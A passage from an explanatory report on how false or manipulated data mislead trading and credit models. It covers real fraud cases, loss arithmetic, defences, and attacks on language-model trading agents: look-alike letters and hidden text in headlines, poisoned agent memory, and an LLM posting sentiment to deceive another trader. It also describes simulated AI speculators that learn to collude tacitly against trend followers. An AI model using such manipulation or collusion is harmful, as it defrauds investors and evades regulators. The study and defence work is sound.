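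Other tests had errors in the opposite direction. One strategy buys the shares whose average recommendation has improved most and sells short those whose average has worsened most. The copies from 2003 to 2005 overstated its profit for the years up to 2000 by 7 to 8%, and the 2002 copy overstated its profit for the period after 2000 by 17%. The strategies remained profitable in every copy, so the errors changed the size of the results more than the conclusions. The study doesn't show that any firm lost money because of the errors.

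In every copy, the changes more often affected bold recommendations, meaning those that differ from most other analysts' views. An attacker poisoning a trading model's training data might well choose such records, but ordinary clerical errors and brokers' requests produced this pattern. An unusual pattern of errors therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that an attack took place.

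The researchers discovered the problem only because they had kept old copies of the data. WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data* reports that they had to withdraw their first draft after Thomson gave them new information. Even specialists with several copies found it hard to tell which records were right.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Were the data false or misleading? | Was the change small? | Did software react? | Is a loss documented? |
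|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Veiby | Misleading, though the trades were real | Yes | Yes | Yes, through gains of about 399,000 kroner, mostly at Timber Hill's expense |
| Coscia | Misleading | No | Yes | Yes, by three firms |
| Sarao and the flash crash | Misleading | No | Yes, but its response to Sarao's orders is disputed | No agreed loss from his orders |
| Associated Press tweet | False | Few words, large change in meaning | Probably, along with people | Only a brief fall in share prices |
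| Avon filing | False | One document, large change in meaning | Unknown | Small gains for the accused trader, but no buyer's loss |
| Tariff headline | False, apparently by mistake | Few words, large change in meaning | Unknown | Only a brief swing in share prices |
| Analyst database | Partly false, by mistake | Up to 21.7% of records between copies | It produced different test results | No |

Only the Norwegian case combines a small change, a clear reaction by software and a documented loss. But Timber Hill's program seems to have followed a fixed rule for changing its prices, and the judgment doesn't describe a model trained on data.

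### Calculated attacks on live models

None of these cases involved a perturbation computed by optimisation against a live trading model. Larsen and Veiby came closest. They watched how the program responded to their trades and worked out how to influence it, a simple black-box attack done by hand. Coscia told investigators that he had noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other, and he had a program written to produce that imbalance. The tweet and the forged filing required no knowledge of any model.

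The record is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because people noticed the known cases for reasons that might not apply to an optimised attack. The Norwegians' trades set off the Oslo exchange's automatic alarms several times, and in most of the suspicious episodes three member firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010). Coscia's average order was 16 times the size of his average filled order, while for most traders the two were similar. Attack software can keep its orders small, and an exchange can't see the forecasts inside a trading firm.

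The victim may not notice the attack either. By chance alone, a model that is normally right 55% of the time will usually be right on between about 52 and 58% of 1,000 forecasts. An attack that made 20 correct forecasts wrong would lower its accuracy by two percentage points, which could easily pass for bad luck. A firm that did discover the attack might keep quiet, because a public complaint could reveal how its model works and that someone had fooled it.

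Suppose that one attack in 100 is noticed, traced to its cause and made public. With 50 attacks, the chance that none became public would be about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). With 500, it would be less than 1%. A lack of public cases would suggest that attacks are not very frequent, but it would not rule out a few dozen. If only one attack in 1,000 became public, even 500 attacks could easily have produced no public cases.

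Courts also rule years after the trades in question. Norway's Supreme Court ruled four years after the last trades in its case, and the American appeals court ruled almost six years after Coscia's. Trading agents for individual investors are so new that courts have probably not yet decided a case about an attack on one.

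## What cases of risk models misled by altered loan data are on record?

Lenders are more likely than trading firms to discover that someone misled them. A bad trade caused by false data looks like any other bad trade, but when a borrower stops paying, the lender has a reason to reopen the file, which usually still contains the false figure. Researchers can also look for patterns across thousands of loans. Most of what they and the courts have found is plain lying, and it's often unclear whether it misled a statistical model, a fixed rule or a loan officer.

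### Assets just above a round number

Mortgage applicants usually state their savings and investments, which could help them keep paying if they lost their jobs. If everyone reported these accurately, about as many people would report amounts just above a round number as just below it. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found significantly more borrowers just above round-number thresholds than just below. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments than those just below, a large difference given that the average delinquency rate was 20%. Among borrowers with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

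An applicant with $48,500 in assets who reports $50,500 raises the figure by only 4%. The missing $2,000 would cover perhaps one monthly payment, so it can't explain much of the difference in delinquency. The people who overstated their assets were probably worse risks in other ways too. Some of the lies may also have been large, since the pattern shows where the false figures ended up but not how far they were from the truth. An applicant with $5,000 could also report $50,500.

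The gap suggests that false figures were common near the thresholds. Honest borrowers just above a threshold should fall behind about as often as those just below it. If only a tenth of the borrowers above it had lied, the gap could be at most 10 points, even if all the liars fell behind. Likewise, a gap of 40 points means that at least 40% of the unverified borrowers just above a threshold differed from those just below it.

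Some of these borrowers may have guessed and rounded up without meaning to deceive, and people who don't know what they own may also manage their debts badly. Garmaise found that misreporting was most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital (weak ties and little trust among neighbours), which is consistent with carelessness as well as deceit. It is also unclear from the pattern whether the figures misled a lender's rule or a loan officer, because a round number can be a cut-off in the rule or can simply impress the officer.

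### Phone habits and a score in Kenya

Applicants can also improve a score without lying, by changing the behaviour that the model measures. In Kenya, several apps lend small sums based on how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested how people respond to such scores. At the time, CGAP, a research group that studies access to finance, estimated that 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan.

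Working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, the researchers built an app that imitated these lenders and gave it to 1,557 people. The app recorded how each person used their phone and used that record to set cash payments. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change each habit, then designed scoring rules that accounted for the changes people would make. They registered the study design in advance.

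A simplified version of the calculation shows how such a rule works. Suppose a score pays w shillings for each extra text message in a week, and that sending d extra messages costs a person (k / 2) × d² shillings in money and trouble. The person's gain is

w × d − (k / 2) × d²

which is largest when d = w / k. The payment then rises by w × d, or w² / k.

If w is 4, someone with a cheap phone plan and time to spare (k = 0.1) sends 40 extra messages and gains 160 shillings in payment. Someone busier (k = 0.4) sends 10 and gains 40 shillings. Their scores now differ by 120 shillings for a reason unrelated to their creditworthiness, and raising the cut-off wouldn't correct that.

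Halving w to 2 cuts the extra messages to 20 and 5, which raise the payments by 40 and 10. The false difference falls from 120 to 30, while people's ordinary texting still counts half as much as before. A rule that accounts for manipulation therefore puts less weight on habits that some people can easily change. It can put more on habits that depend on others, such as how many people call the applicant.

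In the experiment, rules designed this way outperformed those from standard learning methods. Of the lending cases, this one shows most directly that people will change their data to suit a statistical model. However, the changes didn't have to be small, and the data stayed true. The participants also received cash instead of loans, so the experiment can't show how many bad loans a lender would have avoided.

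### Loans chosen to suit the model

Many lenders sell their loans, which gives them their own reason to make borrowers look good. In a securitisation, a lender bundles loans and sells investors bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. The investors never meet the borrowers and rely on a few reported characteristics, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the home.

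In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders had more reason to make loans that rated well on the reported characteristics, even when other information pointed to a worse borrower. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, the University of Michigan's summary of the research, gives job security and upcoming expenses as examples of what a lender learns through personal contact.

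Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 620 default 10% of the time if their jobs are secure and 40% of the time if they aren't. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs, so 90% of the 620-score borrowers it accepts have secure ones. Their default rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. After the lender starts selling its loans, it stops asking, and the share with secure jobs drops to 60%. The default rate rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%, but a model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 13%.

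Rajan and colleagues found this kind of error in the real loans. A model fitted to data from a period of low securitisation predicted too few defaults when securitisation was high, particularly among borrowers for whom the unreported information was more valuable. A loan's interest rate also became a worse predictor of default.

Falling house prices also caused many of the later defaults, but they would have hurt borrowers of all kinds. The errors were concentrated among certain borrowers, so this is evidence that lenders' behaviour mattered, though those borrowers may also have been more exposed to falling prices. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation, so changed incentives can't be the only cause of such failures.

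In this case, lenders misled a statistical model by changing which borrowers' records reached it. They altered none of the records, so checking each application against a payslip would have found nothing wrong.

Other intermediaries did falsify records. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found that 7 to 14% of loans had false information about housing equity (the home's value minus what the owner owes on it). These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The false information probably entered late in the chain between borrower and investor, so the borrowers may have filled in their forms honestly.

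One missing entry can greatly change this figure. A $200,000 home with a $160,000 mortgage appears to leave the owner with 20% equity, but if the record omits a second loan of $40,000, the true equity is zero. Investors who read the disclosures and any model that used them would have underestimated the risk.

### Edited loan records at Tricolor

The largest recent case also concerns what a lender told its financial backers. Tricolor sold used cars in Texas, California and other states, and lent buyers the money for them. Many buyers were Hispanic and had little or no credit history. Tricolor promoted itself as a data-driven lender with sophisticated analytics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says*. It filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025.

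In December 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Daniel Chu, the founder and chief executive of Tricolor Auto, and David Goodgame, its chief operating officer (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, 2025). Jerome Kollar, the finance chief, and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, had already pleaded guilty. Chu denies the charges, so the claims below about his role are allegations.

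Banks lent to Tricolor against a "borrowing base", the total value of the customer loans that met the banks' conditions. Loans too far overdue didn't count. Suppose a bank lends 80% of the value of eligible loans and excludes those more than 60 days overdue. A $15,000 car loan that is 65 days overdue then supports no borrowing. If someone changes the 65 days to 20 in the loan data, it supports $12,000 of borrowing, although the customer still isn't paying.

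Financial Planning's *Tricolor's Excel guy failed to fix numbers in alleged fraud* reports that, according to prosecutors, Chu texted Kollar in July 2022, "Can we work the > 60s". Kollar answered that he and Seibold could "work magic", and by November he had allegedly told Chu that the changes had brought in another $1.3 million of funding, according to Smith (2026), in *SEC: Execs at Subprime Auto Lender Used Bogus Collateral in $1.9B Fundraising Push*. *Money For Nothing* (2026), the law firm Cadwalader's account of the indictment, says they edited the fields for overdue status and last payment date by hand. Some of the loans they presented as sound were so overdue that Tricolor itself had written them off.

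Tricolor also pledged the same loans to more than one lender. On 17 June 2025, Kollar allegedly told an employee to include the same 3,225 car loans in two securitisations. All the customer data can be accurate in such a case, because the false claim is that nobody else has a claim on the loan. A lender can detect the double pledge only by comparing its loan list with those of other lenders.

By August 2025, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. Each edit changed one or two fields, but more than a third of the pledged collateral was false.

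Prosecutors say the altered data got past a fixed test of which loans were eligible and past the people who trusted the reports. In the charging document, they describe the inflated data as "causing the lenders to advance funds Tricolor was not entitled to". None of these accounts mentions the banks using a learned model. A model that estimated the bonds' losses from the same records would have been wrong too, but that is an inference.

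### How lenders noticed

The edits broke the feature constraint that a loan's balance falls as the customer makes payments, because Tricolor's staff had changed the loans' status but not their balances. American Banker's *Tricolor indictment alleges nearly $1B defrauded from banks* reports that in August 2025, one lender found $63 million of loans that Tricolor listed as current although no payment had arrived for 180 days. On a secretly recorded call, Chu complained that Seibold had made the edits while "not thinking that the balance has to reduce".

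Better forgeries would have passed that check. Cadwalader notes that, during audits, Tricolor allegedly entered fake customer payments in its ledgers and altered the records of which lender held each loan. If it had also reduced the balances every month, the loan records could have been fully consistent, but the bank accounts would still have shown that the money never came in.

Bruce Newmark, a consultant whom American Banker interviewed, thinks the auditors missed the fraud at Tricolor because each looked at only one lender's borrowing base. In his view, someone should have added up all the borrowing bases and compared the total with Tricolor's financial statements and bank accounts.

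### The losses and the court cases

Fifth Third reported a loss of $200 million, JPMorgan Chase $170 million, Barclays about $147 million and Triumph Financial $23 million, for a total of about $540 million. Origin Bancorp stopped accruing interest on another $30.1 million of loans.

Tricolor owed its lenders about $923 million when it collapsed, according to the indictment. The SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), a notice of its civil suit, puts the principal outstanding on Tricolor's bonds at more than $945 million. Creditors can recover something from the genuine loans and the cars, so neither figure is the final loss. The two figures may also overlap, so they can't be added. In August 2026, the SEC said the full extent of investors' losses was still unknown.

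False data caused only part of the damage. Interest rates and used-car prices had risen, and more customers were falling behind on payments, so some lenders would probably have lost money even with accurate records. But accurate records would have let them stop lending sooner, before Tricolor owed so much.

Goodgame pleaded guilty in June 2026 and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Chu pleaded not guilty that month to a new eight-count indictment. One count, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, carries a minimum sentence of ten years. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026), Chu's lawyers argue that the case depends on Kollar, who has every reason to blame Chu and who, like Seibold, has admitted destroying records. A judge dismissed a separate suit by investors against JPMorgan,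 Barclays and Fifth Third, which had underwritten the bonds.

In August, the court refused to drop the enterprise charge, and the SEC sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold. Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case* reports that Chu then asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications. The trial is due to begin on 25 January 2027, so no jury had heard the evidence as of early December 2026.

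### Why most lending fraud is plain falsification

No one in these cases used software to search for the smallest change that would fool a credit model. A mortgage applicant can guess that more savings will help, and Tricolor's executives knew which loans their lenders would exclude. Someone who knows the rule doesn't need to calculate anything when one field decides the outcome. A computed perturbation becomes useful when a model weighs many fields together and no single believable lie is enough to change the result.

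Keeping a lie small also gives an applicant limited protection, because a lender either verifies a field or doesn't. If the lender asks for a bank statement, a false $50,500 is about as easy to expose as a false $80,000, and if it doesn't ask, both may pass. Applicants may do better to forge the statement. AI tools that produce convincing documents make this easier, and the forger doesn't need to know anything about the lender's model.

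Most applicants also get too little feedback to find a model's weak points, since they apply once and learn only the decision. A dishonest broker who submits hundreds of applications could compare the approvals with the refusals to work out, by hand or with software, which entries matter and how much to change them. The finished forms would look the same either way, so lenders' files could contain attacks worked out with software that look like ordinary lies, though there is no direct evidence of any.

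Unlike honest mistakes, lies and computed perturbations both alter loan data in ways that favor approval. This makes them detectable in large sets of loans, as when stated assets cluster on one side of a round number. Both can also leave fields that contradict each other, like the balances at Tricolor.

Either can also in effect poison the training data for the next model, even if the liars only wanted a mortgage. Suppose that people who really have $50,000 default 10% of the time, and that a fifth of those who state this amount are lying and default 35% of the time. The default rate for the whole group is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%. If the lender retrains its model on these loans, the model will predict about 15% for everyone who states $50,000, and the honest applicants may pay more for their loans.

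## What does a wrong forecast or risk score cost?

False data costs a lender money only if it changes which loans the lender makes or what the lender charges for them. Likewise, a wrong forecast costs a trading firm money only if it changes a trade.

### From a wrong forecast to a loss

Trading costs money, so most systems ignore small changes in a forecast. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a wealth-management service in which AI agents invest for clients. An agent trades a stock only when the client's holding differs from its target by more than 0.5% of the portfolio. For a client with a $100,000 portfolio whose holding is on target, an error that raises the target by $400 has no effect, but one that raises it by $600 leads to a purchase. No stock can make up more than a quarter of the portfolio, so however wrong the forecast is, it can't put more than $25,000 of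 this client's money into one company.

Suppose a false input makes a firm buy $1 million of a stock it has no good reason to expect to rise. If buying and then selling the stock costs 0.1% in total, the firm loses $1,000 on average. But stocks often move by 1.5% in a day, so the firm could easily gain or lose $15,000 by the next day. If this happened on all 250 trading days of a year, the firm would lose $250,000 on average, but luck would typically shift the result by about $240,000 in either direction, so the firm might not notice that anything was wrong.

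The loss from a wrong forecast depends partly on how long the position is held, because price swings grow roughly with the square root of time. A position held for a minute risks about a twentieth as much as one held for a full trading day. Risk limits can also cap a loss, for instance by triggering a sale when a position has fallen by a set amount, but an attacker who knows the limit can predict the sale.

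In the $1 million example, the $1,000 goes to brokers, the exchange and market makers, and any further loss goes to whoever got a good price trading with the firm. The attacker may not be among them. In Byrd's simulation of learned spoofing, the manipulator kept only a small fraction of what the misled traders lost.

### What an attacker needs to make money

To profit from a price move, an attacker has to buy before the attack, predict how the victims will react, and find enough buyers afterwards. The gain also has to exceed the costs.

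Suppose an attacker buys a $50 share, and a false report then leads other traders to push the price up by 20 cents. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost the attacker 3 cents a share. The attacker's own purchases raise the price and the later sales lower it, which costs another 8 cents a share on 10,000 shares. If this effect grows with the square root of the number of shares, the results are:

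| Shares bought | Gain from the rise | Fees and price gap | Effect of own trades | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $800 | $900 |
| 20,000 | $4,000 | $600 | $2,263 | $1,137 |
| 40,000 | $8,000 | $1,200 | $6,400 | $400 |

Profit falls as the position grows beyond about 20,000 shares. The attacker also pays these costs when the attack fails and the price doesn't move. With 10,000 shares, the attack has to work at least 55% of the time for the attacker to break even, and with 20,000 shares, at least 72%.

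Here the attack works only if the price moves, and moving a price is harder than changing a forecast. Kohli's simulation uses a similar square-root rule for price moves. If its constant is 1 and the share typically moves 1.5% a day, the victims would have to buy about 7% of a normal day's volume to raise the price by 20 cents, or 0.4%. One small firm with a false price feed is unlikely to buy that much. A false report that many firms read is more likely to cause that much buying.

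An attacker can avoid this problem by trading directly with the victim, as Larsen and Veiby did with Timber Hill's program, or by repeating a small gain many times, as Coscia did. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the sentiment of its posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%. This shows that a program can learn the method, but the victim was a simulated trader that relied on the feed.

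### What a misjudged loan costs

Consider a one-year loan of $10,000 at 12% interest. If the borrower repays, the lender earns $1,200. If the borrower defaults, the lender receives no interest and loses 60% of the loan, or $6,000. With a probability of default p, the expected profit before the lender's own funding costs is

(1 − p) × $1,200 − p × $6,000 = $1,200 − $7,200 × p

At a default probability of 5%, the loan earns $840 on average. If the true probability is 20%, it loses $240 on average. The loan breaks even at a default probability of 16.7%, or 11.1% if the lender pays 4% for the money it lends.

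In the logistic regression example at the start, small shifts to every field changed the log-odds by 0.4. Making a 20% risk look like a 5% risk would take almost four times as much, but a shift of 0.4 makes it look like 14.4%. That is enough to get approval from a lender whose cut-off is 16.7%, and the lender then loses $240 on average. The riskiest borrowers who could be approved this way have a default probability of 23% and cost the lender about $455 each. A more cautious cut-off of 10% would prevent much of this loss, because the riskiest borrowers approved would have a default probability of about 14%, and the lender would still earn about $175 on each before funding costs.

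For someone who would have got a loan anyway, the same shift makes a 5% risk look like 3.4%. A lender that sets its rate to earn $840 would then charge 10.8% instead of 12%, and would actually earn about $727. A borrower who repays saves $119, close to the $113 drop in the lender's earnings. Profiting from a false application is easier than profiting from a false forecast, because the borrower doesn't need to already hold a position or find a buyer.

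Other borrowers may bear part of the cost. Suppose a tenth of the borrowers who seem to have a 5% risk of default actually have a 20% risk. The group's average default rate is then 6.5%, and the lender has to charge everyone 13.2% interest to earn the same expected profit of $840 per loan. An honest borrower pays about $116 more. Some of the safest borrowers may go to another lender, which would raise the average risk of those who stay. The lender could instead refuse more applicants, but it loses $840 in expected profit for each applicant with a true 5% risk it turns away, and that applicant has to look elsewhere.

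Banks also use default probabilities to decide how much money to hold against losses. Reserves cover the losses a bank expects, and capital, which comes from shareholders, covers worse ones. The capital figures below follow the formula in the international Basel rules for ordinary consumer loans at banks that use their own models:

| For the $10,000 loan | Default probability 5% | Default probability 20% |
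|---|---|---|
| Expected profit before funding costs | $840 | −$240 |
| Reserve for expected loss | $300 | $1,200 |
| Capital | about $710 | about $1,070 |

If a bank wrongly accepts the 5% figure, it holds $900 too little in reserves and $360 too little in capital per loan. On 10,000 such loans, the shortfalls would be $9 million and $3.6 million. It takes many misjudged loans to weaken a bank, and one false application makes little difference because banks estimate default probabilities for groups of similar loans, using several years of defaults.

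### When many firms rely on the same model

If one trading firm misprices a share, other firms can trade against it, but few are left to do so if they all make the same mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a similar risk in lending. Many banks might use the same open-source component or data library, and an unnoticed error in it could lead them all to charge too little for risky loans. When the losses arrived, the banks might cut lending to everyone. In markets, firms with similar models might hold the same positions and sell together under stress. According to the report, people consulted by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named herding and market concentration as the top risk of generative AI in capital markets.

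The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, similarly warned in 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, according to Investment Executive. Its October 2025 report covers how authorities can monitor firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025)).

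None of these scenarios includes an estimate of how likely such an event is. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, wrote that firms had apparently not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the financial system. She expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and said the Bank was working on simulations of herding by AI traders. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

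A formula in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by Ross, So and colleagues (2026) shows why adding more traders may not help:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of each trader's error, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 traders and no correlation, the variance of the average error is 1% of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 50.5%, and it stays above 50% however many traders there are.

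Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to seven language models. They removed the part of each model's response that tracked the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The shared part was about half the total variance. More capable models agreed more, and two models from the same company didn't agree significantly more than models from different companies. But what was left may not be error, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' views, and traders might sensibly respond to those in similar ways.

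The researchers also simulated a market in which one model controlled some of the traders and the rest traded at random. Prices followed true value more closely when the model controlled more of the traders. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error when the model controlled all the traders was five to seven times the error with random traders alone.

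That multiple is surprisingly large. The true value started at 100, rose to 120 and fell to 90, so a price that stayed at 100 would have been off by about 10 on average. Five to seven times that would be an error of 50 to 70, but traders who fully believed the comments should have started buying once the price was 30% below true value, an error of about 30. Either they kept selling well past that point, or the comparison uses a smaller baseline. The attack was also extreme, because the false comments reached every trader in every round.

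### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. In a simulation study, Kohli calculates that if investors' AI agents were as concentrated, their opinions would vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. False information spread through a single provider would then do about 5.7 times as much damage as in a diversified market. But chatbot use is a rough stand-in, since most of it has nothing to do with investing.

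Yet greater concentration did not increase market-wide selling in the simulation. When the agents shared a mistaken opinion, they mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut all risky investments after prices became volatile or a portfolio lost 15%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. This suggests that a false report about one company would mainly hurt that company's share price, and that an attacker would have to trigger the automatic rules to cause market-wide selling.

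There is much less evidence from real funds. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, used American public filings to compare advisers that disclose AI use with those that don't. They found no clear sign that returns moved together more among the AI group's funds. The AI group's sales overlapped somewhat more in periods of stress, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Advisers that disclose AI use may also use different models, so the study can't show whether shared models cause herding. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a standard measure of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

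### Speculators who exploit trend followers

An attacker may not need false information if many investors react to prices in the same way. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which AI speculators learn to exploit investors who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall.

The speculators use Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that rates every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade:

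new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × latest result

If α is 0.1, an action rated 10 that earns 20 gets a new rating of 11. A more advanced version also accounts for how today's trades will affect later opportunities.

Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The speculators know this and buy together at an average of $104. The rising price attracts trend followers, who push it well above $105. The speculators sell to them at an average of $109, and the price then falls back to $105. Of the speculators' $5 profit per share, $1 comes from knowing the news and $4 from the trend followers, who paid $109 for something worth $105.

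The plan is hard to sustain because each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that the planning algorithms sustained it without communicating. They learned rules that respond to price thresholds, so selling early would likely trigger a reaction from the other speculators. The bubbles appeared when trend following was strong.

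The basic idea is older than AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites earlier theory by De Long and colleagues in which rational speculators amplify the trades of trend followers. Dou and Goldstein add evidence that several algorithms can learn to do this together without making any agreement, so a regulator would have none to find.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. That is true, but the simulated market still differs from a real one. It has a small number of informed speculators, and the other traders who could correct the price have limited means. Real trend followers might also change their strategy after losing money. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) says people may still have an advantage over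 algorithms in many cases.

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied a game in which speculators profit from attacking a market only if enough of them join in. In simulations, Q-learning speculators sometimes used news unrelated to the market's true value to coordinate their attacks. A false signal might therefore set off a joint attack even if it contained no believable information.

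### What limits the damage

When a false report pushes a price too low, traders who know the report is false can buy, which helps correct the price. The market recovered quickly after the false Associated Press tweet, though too late for anyone who had sold near the bottom. These trades can be risky, because the price may move further in the wrong direction first. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites Shleifer and Vishny (1997) on why mispricing can last even when some traders recognise it.

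Trading halts give people time to check the news. American exchanges temporarily stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, a rule that Kohli includes in the simulation. An attack that moves one share's price by 0.4% is far too small to trigger that halt. A halt in a single share, like the one in Avon, can take effect sooner, and may also prevent an attacker who still holds the shares from selling them.

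Human checks help only if they cover the decisions an attacker wants to change. A bank that reviews only refusals, like the one in Luxembourg, protects customers from wrongly low scores but leaves itself exposed to wrongly high ones.

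## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Trading halts and human reviews take effect only after a model has produced a wrong forecast or score. A firm can also act earlier by checking where its data come from, cleaning them, screening them for tampering, or training a model to be robust to small changes. These defences cost money or reduce accuracy even when no one is attacking.

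### Checking the source

A false price sent to one firm differs from the price everyone else receives. Nehemya and colleagues therefore suggest taking the same data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match, though they didn't test this. With three feeds, a firm could use the middle price, so an intruder would have to corrupt two feeds.

Traders can check for tampering by comparing several price feeds, but untampered feeds also differ because of technical faults and because brokers' data arrive at slightly different times. The attack changed the prices of the cheapest group of shares by an average of 3.6 cents. If two untampered feeds often differ by 5 cents, a check that allows such differences would miss the attack, and a stricter one would reject a lot of good data. Each extra feed also costs money, and Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk of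 an attack instead. They note that regulators could compare many brokers' data afterwards, when speed no longer matters. Comparing feeds doesn't help against spoofing, because every feed correctly reports the same misleading orders.

Lenders have more time and better records to check against. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend that lenders use outside sources to verify the fields that most influence the model. Data sent directly by a bank or tax office are harder to fake than a payslip from the applicant. In the earlier example of a $10,000 loan, approving someone with a 20% risk of default lost the lender $240 on average. A $10 check that always exposed such applicants would pay for itself if they made up more than about 4% of the people checked. A lender could save money by first recalculating each score with a lower income, then checking only the applicants who would no longer be approved.

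For news, Wang and Saxena propose two checks they haven't tested. An agent could act only on claims the company has signed or filed. But a signature doesn't prove that a claim is true, only who made it, and early reports of real events usually have none. The forged offer for Avon was on EDGAR, so a filing number alone would not have exposed it. The agent could also wait for independent sources to agree. Counting sources isn't enough, because one attacker can post on several sites and news outlets copy one another, as Reuters and CNBC did with the tariff headline.

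Recording the source and arrival time of every item helps a firm trace the damage from an attack, though it doesn't stop the attack. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional agent that reads an altered headline on day 1, stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is good, and buys shares on days 3 and 5. Deleting the headline on day 6 would leave the belief in the agent's memory. To find every affected trade, a reviewer would need to know which decisions used that belief. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

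### Cleaning the input

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces Cyrillic look-alike letters with their Latin equivalents before a headline reaches the language model. It stopped their own attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

An attacker can easily switch to characters that the filter doesn't cover, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Google". Replacing every vertical bar with an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use the bar as a separator. Filters for hidden text have a similar weakness. A program that removes text marked as invisible in the page's code can still miss text with a font size of zero or a colour close to the background's.

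Another option is to use a language model that is less affected by altered text, as OpenAI's o3 mostly was. Without an attack, however, the trading system using o3 returned 2.7 percentage points less over the 14 months than the one using FinLLaMA. A one-day attack with look-alike letters changed o3's return by 3.4 points less, on average, than FinLLaMA's. Even if every change were a loss, o3 would earn more on average only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months were above about 80% (2.7 / 3.4). The 2.7-point gap comes from one simulated period and could be due to chance. Still, a filter that takes a fraction of a second is a cheaper defence against this attack than a less profitable model.

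### Detecting altered data

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors to recognise their price perturbation. One compared each input with the most similar examples it had seen, and the other was a neural network. The researchers gave both a large advantage by providing the exact perturbation and the share of altered data, which was 10% in training and testing. The first detector still failed to find the altered inputs. The neural network found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both got worse over the six weeks of testing, so a firm would have to retrain them every few weeks.

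Nehemya and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs because recognising an abnormal price pattern requires a good model of normal prices, which is close to what the whole trading system is designed to produce.

Spoofing is easier to detect because the orders leave a pattern. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) trained a detector on the five best prices on each side of the order book. They inserted artificial spoofing into one day of real data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. Their best version caught 95% of the spoofing, but only 40% of its alarms were correct.

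If spoofing were a tenth as common and the detector raised false alarms on ordinary trading at the same rate, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. An exchange's investigators might accept that, since they can examine each alarm later, but a trading program that ignored the order book at every alarm would often discard good data. The detector also learned from labelled examples of the artificial spoofing, so it may miss real spoofers who behave differently.

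False news reports are even harder to filter out, because a true report can use the same words. Wang and Saxena's false reports were effective because they named sources and used urgent wording, but genuine breaking news typically does both, so a filter that blocked reports with these features would also block the news an agent most needs.

### Adversarial training on prices

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed examples so that it resists them. In its standard form, it looks for the model settings θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

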